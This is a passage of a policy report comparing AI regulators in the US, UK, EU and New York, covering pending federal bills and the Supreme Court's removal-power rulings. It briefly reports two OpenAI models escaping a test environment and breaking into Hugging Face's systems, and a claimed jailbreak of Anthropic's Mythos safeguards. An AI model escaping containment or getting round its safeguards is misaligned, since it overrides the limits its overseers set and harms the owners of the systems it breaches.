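The government's voluntary testing framework is also secret, so outsiders cannot check the terms under which companies take part. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials later refused to hand over key documents about it, despite reaching an agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for the documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

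In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, and CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. That month the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the office about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job. In November ABC News reported that the office still had no permanent head and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

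Critics fear that political staff will alter or bury inconvenient findings. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the office more attention and money. Their argument has some support, because CAISI had little influence when it was far from the White House. CAISI seems to have tested one of two Anthropic models only days before the government cut off foreign access to both in June, yet Transformer concluded that a contest among White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders decided the matter. CAISI also has no legal powers, and according to its official web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads only unclassified evaluations of national security risks.

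A founding law could have prevented some of these losses. If Congress had protected the director from dismissal without cause, the White House could not have removed Burns so easily. If the law had also required CAISI to publish its assessments, officials could not lawfully have ordered a pause. The bill that Roll Call described would at least give the office a legal basis. But no statute could have kept Christiano from leaving or made the president's advisers pay attention to a test result.

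### AISI gains influence without legal powers

Like CAISI, AISI cannot compel developers to do anything, but it has grown much larger. In 2023 the Sunak government committed £100 million to a Frontier AI Taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who reported directly to the prime minister. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised the government early access to models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November.

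These advantages reinforced one another. The money let the institute hire researchers who might otherwise have gone to a company, and access to unreleased models gave them work they could not easily do at a university. Once they found flaws that developers had missed, the developers had a practical reason to send the next model. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and those Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

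This is useful but limited evidence of competence, because developers write those documents and choose what to put in them. CAISI may also have found problems that it reported privately or that officials preferred to keep secret. It is safer to conclude that AISI does work that developers value enough to acknowledge than that CAISI found nothing.

AISI also has ties to other parts of the British government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to the work of regulators that do have legal powers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 the government chose a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as AISI's interim director. So although AISI's testers cannot order a developer to fix a dangerous capability, they can report it to people who can act.

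Like Carpenter's agencies, AISI has built a reputation, but it has not yet gained the additional authority that they went on to acquire. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but two years later Transformer still described AISI as lacking direct regulatory powers. Its access to models is also insecure. Most of the companies it tests are American, so the US government could order them to end that access even if they wanted to cooperate.

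A new British government could undo much of this without repealing any law. Ministers could cut AISI's budget, merge it into another team, replace its director or stop it from publishing. Leung's advisory job depends on the prime minister of the day. A statute would slow some of these changes, though in a parliamentary system it would probably not prevent them for long. A new government would find it harder to withdraw what AISI has already released, including Inspect, its free software for testing models.

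AISI has survived one change of party. Labour took office in July 2024, kept the institute and gave it its current name in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change of party was a fairly easy test, because Labour had campaigned for stricter rules on frontier AI, and AISI has not yet had to answer to ministers who thought creating it was a mistake.

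### The EU AI Office gets real powers and a small testing unit

The AI Act gives the supervisory powers to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which also proposes laws, enforces competition rules and negotiates trade deals. The Commission exercises these powers through the AI Office, which has no separate legal identity and whose staff are Commission employees. A fine on a developer is formally a Commission decision, which the developer can challenge before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

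Being inside the Commission lets the office use lawyers who have fought large technology companies before, and it means the office does not need to send recommendations to another body for approval. The European Medicines Agency, which is separate from the Commission, assesses new drugs, but the Commission formally authorises them. The arrangement also offers some protection from party politics. EU law forbids commissioners to take instructions from national governments, and the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission only as a whole and by a two-thirds majority.

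But AI enforcement can conflict with the Commission's other aims, such as helping European AI companies grow and avoiding trade disputes with the United States, home to most frontier developers. In September 2025 it reportedly delayed a competition fine on Google because its trade commissioner was worried about American tariffs. It imposed the fine, of nearly €3 billion, a few days later. Officials might feel similar pressure if they wanted to withdraw an American model from the European market.

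Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, describes the office's approach during that year as very cooperative. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

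The powers came just after an incident that might have called for them. In July two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A legal right to information is of little use in an emergency if officials don't know there is anything to ask about.

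The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks received extra questions. More than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and training data, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which might help with the problem Benifei raised. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

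On September 11, in answer to a question about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before. So far, the reported enforcement consists of questions and warnings. These go beyond what CAISI or AISI can do, because a developer cannot decline to cooperate with the Commission. They do not yet show whether the Commission would go through with a recall, or whether the courts would uphold one.

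The office may also struggle to check companies' answers to its requests. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is roughly one person for every company that received a request, and each company may have several models to examine. If the unit has to rely on developers' own test results, the office's power to demand documents will be more useful than its power to evaluate models.

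### What could explain the differences

CAISI and AISI are the clearest comparison because they began at almost the same time, with similar jobs and no power to compel anyone. AISI's progress shows that a testing office can become competent and influential without a statute, so CAISI's lack of one cannot fully explain its troubles, although it made several of them easier to inflict.

It is much harder to say which difference between AISI and CAISI mattered most. AISI has had more money and staff and steadier political support, and each probably helped bring the others. The two governments also have different interests. A damaging report on an American model could embarrass a company that the White House sees as part of its competition with China, but British ministers have less reason to mind. If Congress had given CAISI $90 million a year, it might have become as useful as AISI, but the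 White House might also have moved sooner to control it.

The EU case adds some evidence that strong powers take longer to put into use. AISI was testing models within months of its founding, while the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on such models until two years after the Act became law. Legislators may need time to agree on strong powers, and companies may need time to prepare for them. Four months of enforcement is too short a period to judge whether the powers were worth the wait. The EU also differs from Britain and the United States in too many other ways for anyone to attribute the results to the AI Act alone.

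### New York's new office

New York will soon have a smaller AI body backed by statute. Legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, according to CSIS. The version legislators passed left enforcement to the attorney general and created no dedicated office. Hochul negotiated amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The same deal gave the law a permanent staff by creating an office in the Department of Financial Services.

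The office will write rules, receive incident reports and publish an annual report, and the attorney general will take developers to court. The office has no power to approve models before release. A future governor could not abolish the office without the legislature, but could still influence it, because the governor nominates the superintendent who runs the department.

The law does not take effect until January, so the office has no enforcement record yet. However, its parent department has required banks and insurers to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours since 2017, the same deadline frontier developers will face. The department's staff know how to run such a system, but they will need new colleagues who can tell whether an AI developer's report describes a minor fault or a dangerous model.

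## What has bargaining in Congress done to the proposed AI regulator?

New York's office came out of a single deal between the governor and the legislature. Bargaining over a federal regulator has gone on since June 2026, much of it through published drafts, so anyone can compare the versions to see which clauses were added or removed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced the main series of drafts.

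### Federal oversight in exchange for state law

Their first version was a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* was 269 pages long, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). It also covered schools, jobs and research, but its central proposal was a trade in which the federal government would begin to oversee frontier developers and the states would stop regulating the development of AI models. The second half of that trade is called preemption, which means that federal law displaces state law.

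The draft's two halves, preemption of state laws and federal safety duties, appealed to different people. Companies that operate nationally usually prefer one set of rules to several, and states were adding more. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft appeared within weeks of Illinois passing its frontier bill. Obernolte's side argued for uniformity, and the sponsors' summary of their later bill presents national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, Ripon Advance reported. The federal duties appealed to people worried about catastrophic risk, because no federal statute yet required frontier developers to assess such risks. The two camps overlap, since Obernolte also defends the safety duties and Trahan put her name to the preemption.

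The June draft would have put the regulator, CAISI, into law under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, and authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, about ten times its present budget. CAISI could also have charged fees to large developers and to the private auditors it licensed, kept the money, and paid scientists and engineers up to the vice president's salary. The director would have had a place in any White House process on AI policy and a right to send findings directly to the National Security Council.

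The draft was weaker on powers. CAISI could license auditors, collect incident reports and refer violations to the Attorney General, but no official could stop a model simply because it was dangerous. Another clause barred every level of government from regulating an activity using information about it that a company had given CAISI. Read broadly, this might have left CAISI unable to use what it knew about a hazard, although the draft also required the director to refer problems found in audits for enforcement. The draft also listed 27 duties for the director, from licensing auditors to keeping a list of occupations that need AI training.

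CAISI, the main federal duties and the preemption of state law would all have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Developers would have had up to a year to publish safety plans and hire auditors, so those duties might have applied for only two years, while the preemption would have lasted all three.

Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Tech Policy Press reported that civil society, AI safety and labour groups criticised the preemption in particular. The preemption reached well beyond frontier safety, and Trahan's own office told reporters that it would displace a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026),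 one safety group complained that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

### More power, and hardly any office

On July 23 Obernolte introduced a much shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, with five original cosponsors, including Trahan. The 74-page bill leaves out the provisions on schools, jobs and research. It also leaves out a study of government pressure on AI companies over lawful speech, and the June draft's protection for employees who report violations. CAISI does not appear in the text.

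Most of CAISI's regulatory duties pass to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill creates this post in its 21st definition, which adds only that the Secretary shall appoint the holder. The bill does not set up an office, authorise funding or allow special hiring.

In November, Trahan proposed revisions that would create an Office of AI Security with a Senate-confirmed head and let states keep stronger laws. The table's last column covers only those revisions.

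| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's revisions, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | CAISI, with a founding section of its own | None established | Office of AI Security |
| Head | Director appointed by the Commerce Secretary | Under Secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary | Head confirmed by the Senate |
| Authorised money | $100 million a year for three years | None | |
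| Fees | From auditors and large developers, to cover the whole scheme | From large developers, to cover registration | |
| Hiring | Exempt from ordinary civil service pay rules | No special authority | |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | |
| State laws displaced | Any that specifically regulate the development of AI models | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Stronger state laws survive |
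| Expiry | Three years | None | |

The July bill gives the regulator more power than the June draft did but less means of using it. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model, even one used only internally. The bill also drops the ban on basing regulation on information that companies hand over, requires faster incident reports, and has no expiry date. But the Under Secretary would have to write several sets of rules within 180 days, license auditors, and review every incident report that developers file, and the bill provides for no staff to do this.

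The missing authorisation matters a little less than it seems to, because Congress can fund an office without first authorising a figure, as it has funded CAISI. An authorisation only permits Congress to spend up to a certain sum, and a separate law, called an appropriation, provides the money. A figure in the statute would still help the regulator's supporters argue for funding in the yearly budget negotiations. Fees would be a poor substitute, because the office might not be able to keep them. The July bill lets the Under Secretary charge enough to run the register of developers, but unlike the June draft, it does not expressly let the office keep the money. Federal agencies must normally pay their receipts into the Treasury unless a statute provides otherwise.

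Trahan's revisions would fix part of this. An office that is named and established in the law is easier to fund. Senate confirmation, which the other Under Secretaries of Commerce already need, would let senators reject a nominee who knew nothing about AI or was too close to a developer. But a confirmation fight can leave a post empty for months, which would be awkward for a regulator with rules due in its first six months. Confirmation also wouldn't help the office find engineers.

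### What the states would give up

The July preemption is narrower than June's. It covers three subjects, all tied to catastrophic risk: what developers must disclose, who must audit them, and which incidents they must report. States could still enforce general laws, protect children from harmful AI systems, regulate how businesses use AI, and set conditions on what their own agencies buy. California's law on training-data summaries would probably survive because it is not about catastrophic risk. As in June, state attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue developers who break the federal rules.

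However, those three subjects are central to the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the July preemption would be permanent. It's also unclear how much existing state law the bill would preempt. The bill forbids a state to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers. "New" might mean obligations that a state adds after Congress acts, which would leave the three existing laws in force. It might also mean any duty that goes beyond the federal ones, in which case the ban on enforcement would cover much of what the states have already passed. A judge would have to decide between these readings, probably after a developer had sued.

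On the second reading, timing is a serious problem. The preemption clause has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. Large developers would then have a year to publish their safety plans. The strictest outside assessments would not begin until a year after the Under Secretary licensed an assessor with available capacity, and the bill sets no date for that licence.

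Suppose the president had signed the bill on September 1, 2026, and a developer had lost control of a model that October without putting anyone's life in immediate danger. California's requirement to report the incident within 15 days might no longer have applied, and the federal reporting channel would not have been due until the end of February 2027. If the Under Secretary's post had still been vacant by then, the channel might not have existed even at that point.

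This makes the bargain lopsided. State laws can stop applying without any new staff, but federal oversight can't begin until the regulator has a head, staff and rules. If Congress never funds the office, supporters of preemption will still have everything they bargained for, but the oversight that the statute promised in return will never begin.

Congress has two obvious remedies. It could delay preemption until the federal rules are in force, which even some of the bill's supporters have asked for. Or it could make the federal rules a floor that states may exceed, as Trahan's November revisions would in effect do. Illinois could then go on requiring a yearly independent audit whether or not the federal scheme worked. But developers would lose much of what they wanted, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, so Republican sponsors may ask for something else in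 return.

### Who would lead under the rival bills

Other members of Congress have proposed quite different regulators. They disagree even about which department should have the job.

| Proposal | Who would lead | What that person could order |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (2026) | CAISI's director | Nothing; CAISI would go on testing and developing standards |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Secretary of Energy | Developers to submit models for testing before deployment |
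| Homeland Security shutdown bill (2026) | Department of Homeland Security | The shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks (2026) | Unsettled | The blocking of unsafe models, under the draft reported in September |
| SAFE AI Act (2026) | Outline only | Outline only |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | An Under Secretary of Commerce, confirmed by the Senate | A halt to the deployment of a model without adequate safeguards |

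According to Roll Call, Obernolte also sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act, the CAISI bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June. Its funding ceiling of $20 million is a fifth of the yearly sum in the draft he released with Trahan three weeks earlier. The larger sum may have been partly a concession to win support for preemption, which the smaller bill does not seek. Alternatively, the Science Committee may have wanted a cheaper bill.

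Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed putting the Energy Department, whose laboratories already handle nuclear secrets, in charge of testing advanced AI models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar developers from deploying such a model unless they took part in the department's testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. It would also require the Energy Secretary to report to Congress on options for permanent oversight, including nationalisation. The bill has a Republican sponsor and would give government much more control than the FRONTIER Act, so party alone does not predict who wants a weak regulator.

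A bipartisan group introduced the Homeland Security bill in July in response to OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, and it would let the department shut down systems it judged capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The same incident led Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, to seek rules on containing models in the FRONTIER Act (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He wanted a committee to amend and vote on the act in September.

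Senate talks led by the Republican leader John Thune, the Commerce Committee's chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar stalled in September, before the negotiators had settled who could block an unsafe model. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The SAFE AI Act is still an outline, so there is no legislative text specifying who would lead its regulator or what that person could order.

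The oldest proposal in the table is the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, introduced it with senators from both parties in December 2024, weeks before that Congress ended. It would have established an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary. Trahan's revisions bring the FRONTIER Act close to this arrangement. The FRONTIER Act's drafters already had this bipartisan model of a properly constituted office in July but didn't use it.

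### Did anyone want the office to be weak?

Moe's theory of deliberate weakness predicts that opponents will trade their votes for clauses that weaken the agency. The FRONTIER Act's office would be weak, at least at first, but the bill's text could also have several more ordinary explanations.

Committee jurisdiction could explain why CAISI was dropped from the bill. In the House, the Science Committee has authority over NIST, CAISI's parent agency, while the Energy and Commerce Committee has authority over interstate and foreign commerce. The June draft amended a law on AI research and sent CAISI's annual report to the Science Committee. The July bill sends its reports to Energy and Commerce and other committees, but not to Science. Its definitions also repeatedly use the phrase "interstate or foreign commerce", though that wording may also serve another purpose, since Congress's constitutional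 power to regulate AI companies rests largely on its power over commerce. A bill about NIST would give the Science Committee a claim to review it, and that committee had just approved its own CAISI bill. Dropping the whistleblower section could likewise have kept out the committee that handles employment law.

Budget rules are a plausible reason the $100 million is missing. In recent Congresses, House Republican leaders have asked sponsors of new programmes to state an exact sum and offset it with a cut elsewhere. A sponsor who names no sum postpones that argument. If this is what happened, the weakness came from a procedure that applies to every new office, not just to an AI regulator.

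The July bill also shows clear signs of haste. It refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", though that section has numbered paragraphs and no such subsection, and one list of findings breaks off after "and". The June draft had similar faults, including a definition of "foreign adversary" for a section that refers only to foreign competitors. Hurried drafters could easily have put the Under Secretary into the definitions as a placeholder, meaning to write the founding section later. They could also have carried over the method of appointment without much thought, because the June draft already let the Secretary choose CAISI's director.

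Three other clauses are worded too carefully to be accidental. The Under Secretary could raise, but not lower, the thresholds that decide which developers the law covers. The Commerce Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary about an emergency order, but could issue or refuse one without the Under Secretary's agreement. Such orders would become the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers had reason to want this last limit after the government's sudden action against Anthropic's models in June, and so did anyone who feared partisan use of the power. However, the public record does not show who asked for any of the three clauses.

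Preemption is the only feature with a public history of demands, and the pressure to change it came largely from people who wanted more regulation. They objected to the broad June version, and the July bill narrowed it. At least one critic of the June draft then called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. This ordinary coalition-building fits Moe's general picture of agencies as the product of bargains, but it does not support the stronger claim that opponents sabotaged this agency.

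The sponsors also have a reasonable case for a small office. Obernolte wants to protect the public from catastrophic risk while giving developers clear rules. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, stresses that the bill covers only a handful of companies (Ripon Advance). Private assessors would do most of the technical work, so the government might need dozens of experts rather than hundreds. Critics can answer that judging the assessors' work also takes experts. An Under Secretary without them would have to trust the assessors, who depend on developers for access. The critics seem right about the bill as introduced, since even a very small office needs more than one official.

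The sponsors' next moves should be better evidence than the bill's text of why the office is weak. Trahan has already tried to fill the gap. If her Republican partners accept a founding section and a budget without asking for anything in return, haste or procedure probably caused the omission. If they demand broader preemption in exchange, they will be using the office's weakness as leverage, even if it began as an oversight.

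### After January

The FRONTIER Act is still pending, with only weeks left before this Congress ends. On September 16 Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act on AI immediately, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). On September 29 leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on model safety with President Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month, Lau and colleagues reported.

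Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will choose the committee chairs and decide which text comes up for a vote, so Trahan's version could become the starting point. Committees will keep arguing about which of them has jurisdiction over CAISI, but leaders from a single party can settle the dispute more easily when they want a bill to pass.

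Any law will still need Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, which means at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or every Democrat plus about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Preemption is the most valuable thing Democrats can offer for those votes, so it will probably return in some form. A version that starts only when federal rules are in force might suit both sides better than the July text.

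Democrats will also be designing an office inside a department that Trump's appointees run, so they have a stronger reason to insist on Senate confirmation, which they would control for at least two years, and to keep state laws as a backstop. Some may prefer to wait until 2029 in the hope of a friendlier president. But two more years without a regulator could allow serious harm from the hazards that worry them most, and it may be easier to strengthen a slightly weakened office that already has a staff than to create a new one.

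Congressional committees don't need the president's signature to subpoena documents or question executives under oath. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale says it expects such oversight to increase. It advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. Investigations could also establish facts that aren't in the bill texts, including who asked for the FRONTIER Act's more restrictive clauses.

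## Can a regulator be protected from the president and the party in power?

Democrats who want to keep a new AI office out of the hands of Trump's appointees could once have turned to the standard solution, a commission whose members the president could not dismiss without cause. In 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an "independent oversight body" to license AI developers, and industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress (Wilf-Townsend 2026, *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*). On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss the members of such a commission at will. The Commerce Secretary had taken two AI models offline with a single letter on June 12.

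### The parts of independence

Fixed terms, removal protection and seats reserved for both parties can make an agency more independent. Having its own lawyers can also help, because they can go to court even if the Justice Department would rather drop the case. An agency exempt from White House review can issue a rule without first sending the draft to the president's budget office.

Kirti Datla and Richard Revesz examined seven such features in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (2013). They found that none, not even removal protection, was common to all the agencies that people call independent. The Securities and Exchange Commission's statute, for example, has no removal clause, but for decades presidents and courts acted as though it had one.

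Jennifer Selin's *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2015) uses 50 structural features to estimate how independent 321 federal agencies are. Its statistical model gives more weight to the features that reveal more about independence, which it infers from the pattern across all the agencies. Each agency gets two estimates, one for limits on politicians' choice of who runs it and one for limits on their power to review what it does.

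An agency can score high on one dimension and low on the other. For example, Congress could let the president replace an AI regulator's head at any time but require the staff's test reports to go straight to Congress without White House clearance. Selin's scores describe legal design, so they don't measure whether a president sways decisions informally, such as by calling the chair.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

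The Constitution sets out how the president appoints officials, but impeachment is the only way of removing them that it mentions. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a postmaster, the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss executive officers without the Senate's consent. It made a large exception in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, although the law allowed this only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for back pay. The Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and involved no executive power, so Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss its commissioners.

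Congress then created dozens of agencies modeled on the FTC, including the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The Court began to narrow the exception in 2010. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it held that Congress could not give removal protection to a director who ran such an agency alone. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress might solve the problem by turning the bureau into a commission. For the next six years, anyone drafting a law for an independent AI regulator had good reason to prefer a commission to a director.

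In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, but in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) six Supreme Court justices upheld her dismissal and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Roberts argued that because the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, officials who help exercise it must answer to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss them. He found support in the First Congress, which created the first departments in 1789 on the understanding that the president could remove their heads. The FTC exercises executive power by writing binding rules, investigating companies and deciding cases against them, and suing in federal court. Roberts also thought that *Humphrey's Executor* had relied on an almost fictional account of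 the FTC and that nobody could say which agencies the decision covered.

An AI regulator that wrote binding rules, ordered changes to a model or took a developer to court would exercise the same kinds of power. The president could dismiss all of its commissioners, however many Congress gave it.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the First Congress settled only that the president had a removal power, not whether Congress could limit it. Congress and more than a dozen presidents then built independent commissions for well over a century. She also argued that other protections lose much of their force without limits on removal. A president who dislikes a party-balance rule can fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty. When the Court ruled, the FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans. The Court had already let Trump dismiss members of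 the Consumer Product Safety Commission while the larger question was pending, according to the ABA Journal. The removal clause that had survived the Reagan administration's attack on the commission did not protect them.

### Where removal protection might survive

The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day as Slaughter's case, five justices upheld the governors' removal protection and said that Cook was entitled to notice and a chance to respond. They relied on the precedent of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation had kept free from presidential control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*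 (2026). The Service expects the Court to look for similar early precedents if other agencies ask for an exception. It is hard to think of one for an AI regulator. Even for the Federal Reserve, the Court has not settled how much executive power a protected governor may exercise, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

A more promising exception covers bodies with no executive power. Roberts wrote that Congress may still set up independent agencies to assist it with its own work, and he cited an earlier case that described investigating and reporting as this kind of assistance. A body that tested frontier models and reported to Congress might qualify, but one that could fine a developer would not.

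The justices also left open whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official, from removal. Older decisions let Congress protect some of them, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) warns that the new ruling may have undermined those decisions. If Congress wrote CAISI into law as a testing office under the Commerce Secretary, courts might uphold a clause protecting its director. The same clause would be much harder to defend for an official with the powers that the FRONTIER Act gives its Under Secretary.

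Congress can give an AI body power over developers, or it can try to protect the body's leader from the president, but it probably can't do both.

| Feature | Position after June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Removal protection for agency heads | Unconstitutional where they exercise executive power, except at the Federal Reserve |
| Fixed terms | Lawful, but the president can end one early |
| Party balance | Still in many statutes, but the president can dismiss the other party's members |
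| Separate litigation | Still possible, though a 2025 executive order tells agencies to follow the president's reading of the law |
| Freedom from White House review | The same order ended it for many independent agencies |
| Minimum attendance or extra votes before acting | The Court has never questioned such rules |

### Do insulated agencies last longer?

David Lewis studied more than 400 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). He found that 62 percent of them had been terminated, often after a change in which party held power. Government agencies are therefore much less permanent than their reputation suggests.

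In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management in the United States* (2004), Lewis found that agencies insulated from the president were more durable than agencies that were not. He used survival analysis, which estimates an agency's risk of termination at each age, given that it has lasted until then, and accounts for other influences on that risk.

A small difference in the yearly risk of closure becomes large over time. If 2 percent of insulated agencies and 4 percent of other agencies closed each year, about 60 percent of the insulated agencies would remain after 25 years, but only 36 percent of the others. Lewis concluded that presidents would inherit more and more agencies that they could not easily direct.

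Lewis's finding does not prove that insulation kept the agencies alive, because a coalition strong enough to win protections for its agency may also be strong enough to defend it later. His definition of insulation also combined several features, such as a commission, fixed terms and a place outside the cabinet departments, so his results don't show how much removal protection contributed.

The Supreme Court struck down the clause limiting the president's power to remove FTC commissioners but left the agency and its powers in place. An AI commission designed like the FTC might still be hard to abolish, since that would take an act of Congress, but a hostile president could take control of it within days. Its durability would then be a mixed blessing for its founders, because opponents who might have wanted to close it before 2026 could now use it instead.

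### The order to cut off Fable and Mythos

The government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 is the clearest case so far of political appointees restricting a frontier model. On June 9, Anthropic launched Fable 5, which was open to the public, and the more capable Mythos 5. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it would need a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the restriction also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every customer, and did so that night.

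An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, meaning that it could get around the safeguards that stop the model from helping with dangerous requests. Officials had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. They wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. This security case is serious because a model that finds software flaws quickly can help attackers as well as defenders, and a short delay gives defenders time to repair the most important systems. Officials also had a reason to keep the details private, because publishing a working jailbreak would teach others how to use it.

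Anthropic disputed the facts. In its statement on the order, it said that American officials, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a general way around them. Anthropic (2026) later reported that older Claude models, two OpenAI models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all reproduce the demonstration that had worried officials. If so, keeping foreigners away from Fable would have done little for security. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and outsiders could not see the government's evidence. It was also unclear which model was the target, since the official described a jailbreak of Mythos while Anthropic described one that affected Fable.

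Lutnick's department cited no published standard that either model had failed, and Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Wilf-Townsend calls parts of the episode troubling because the government acted alone and in secret, and seemed to single out one company when competitors might have posed a similar risk. A large group of cybersecurity experts also objected that the order harmed the defenders who were using the models.

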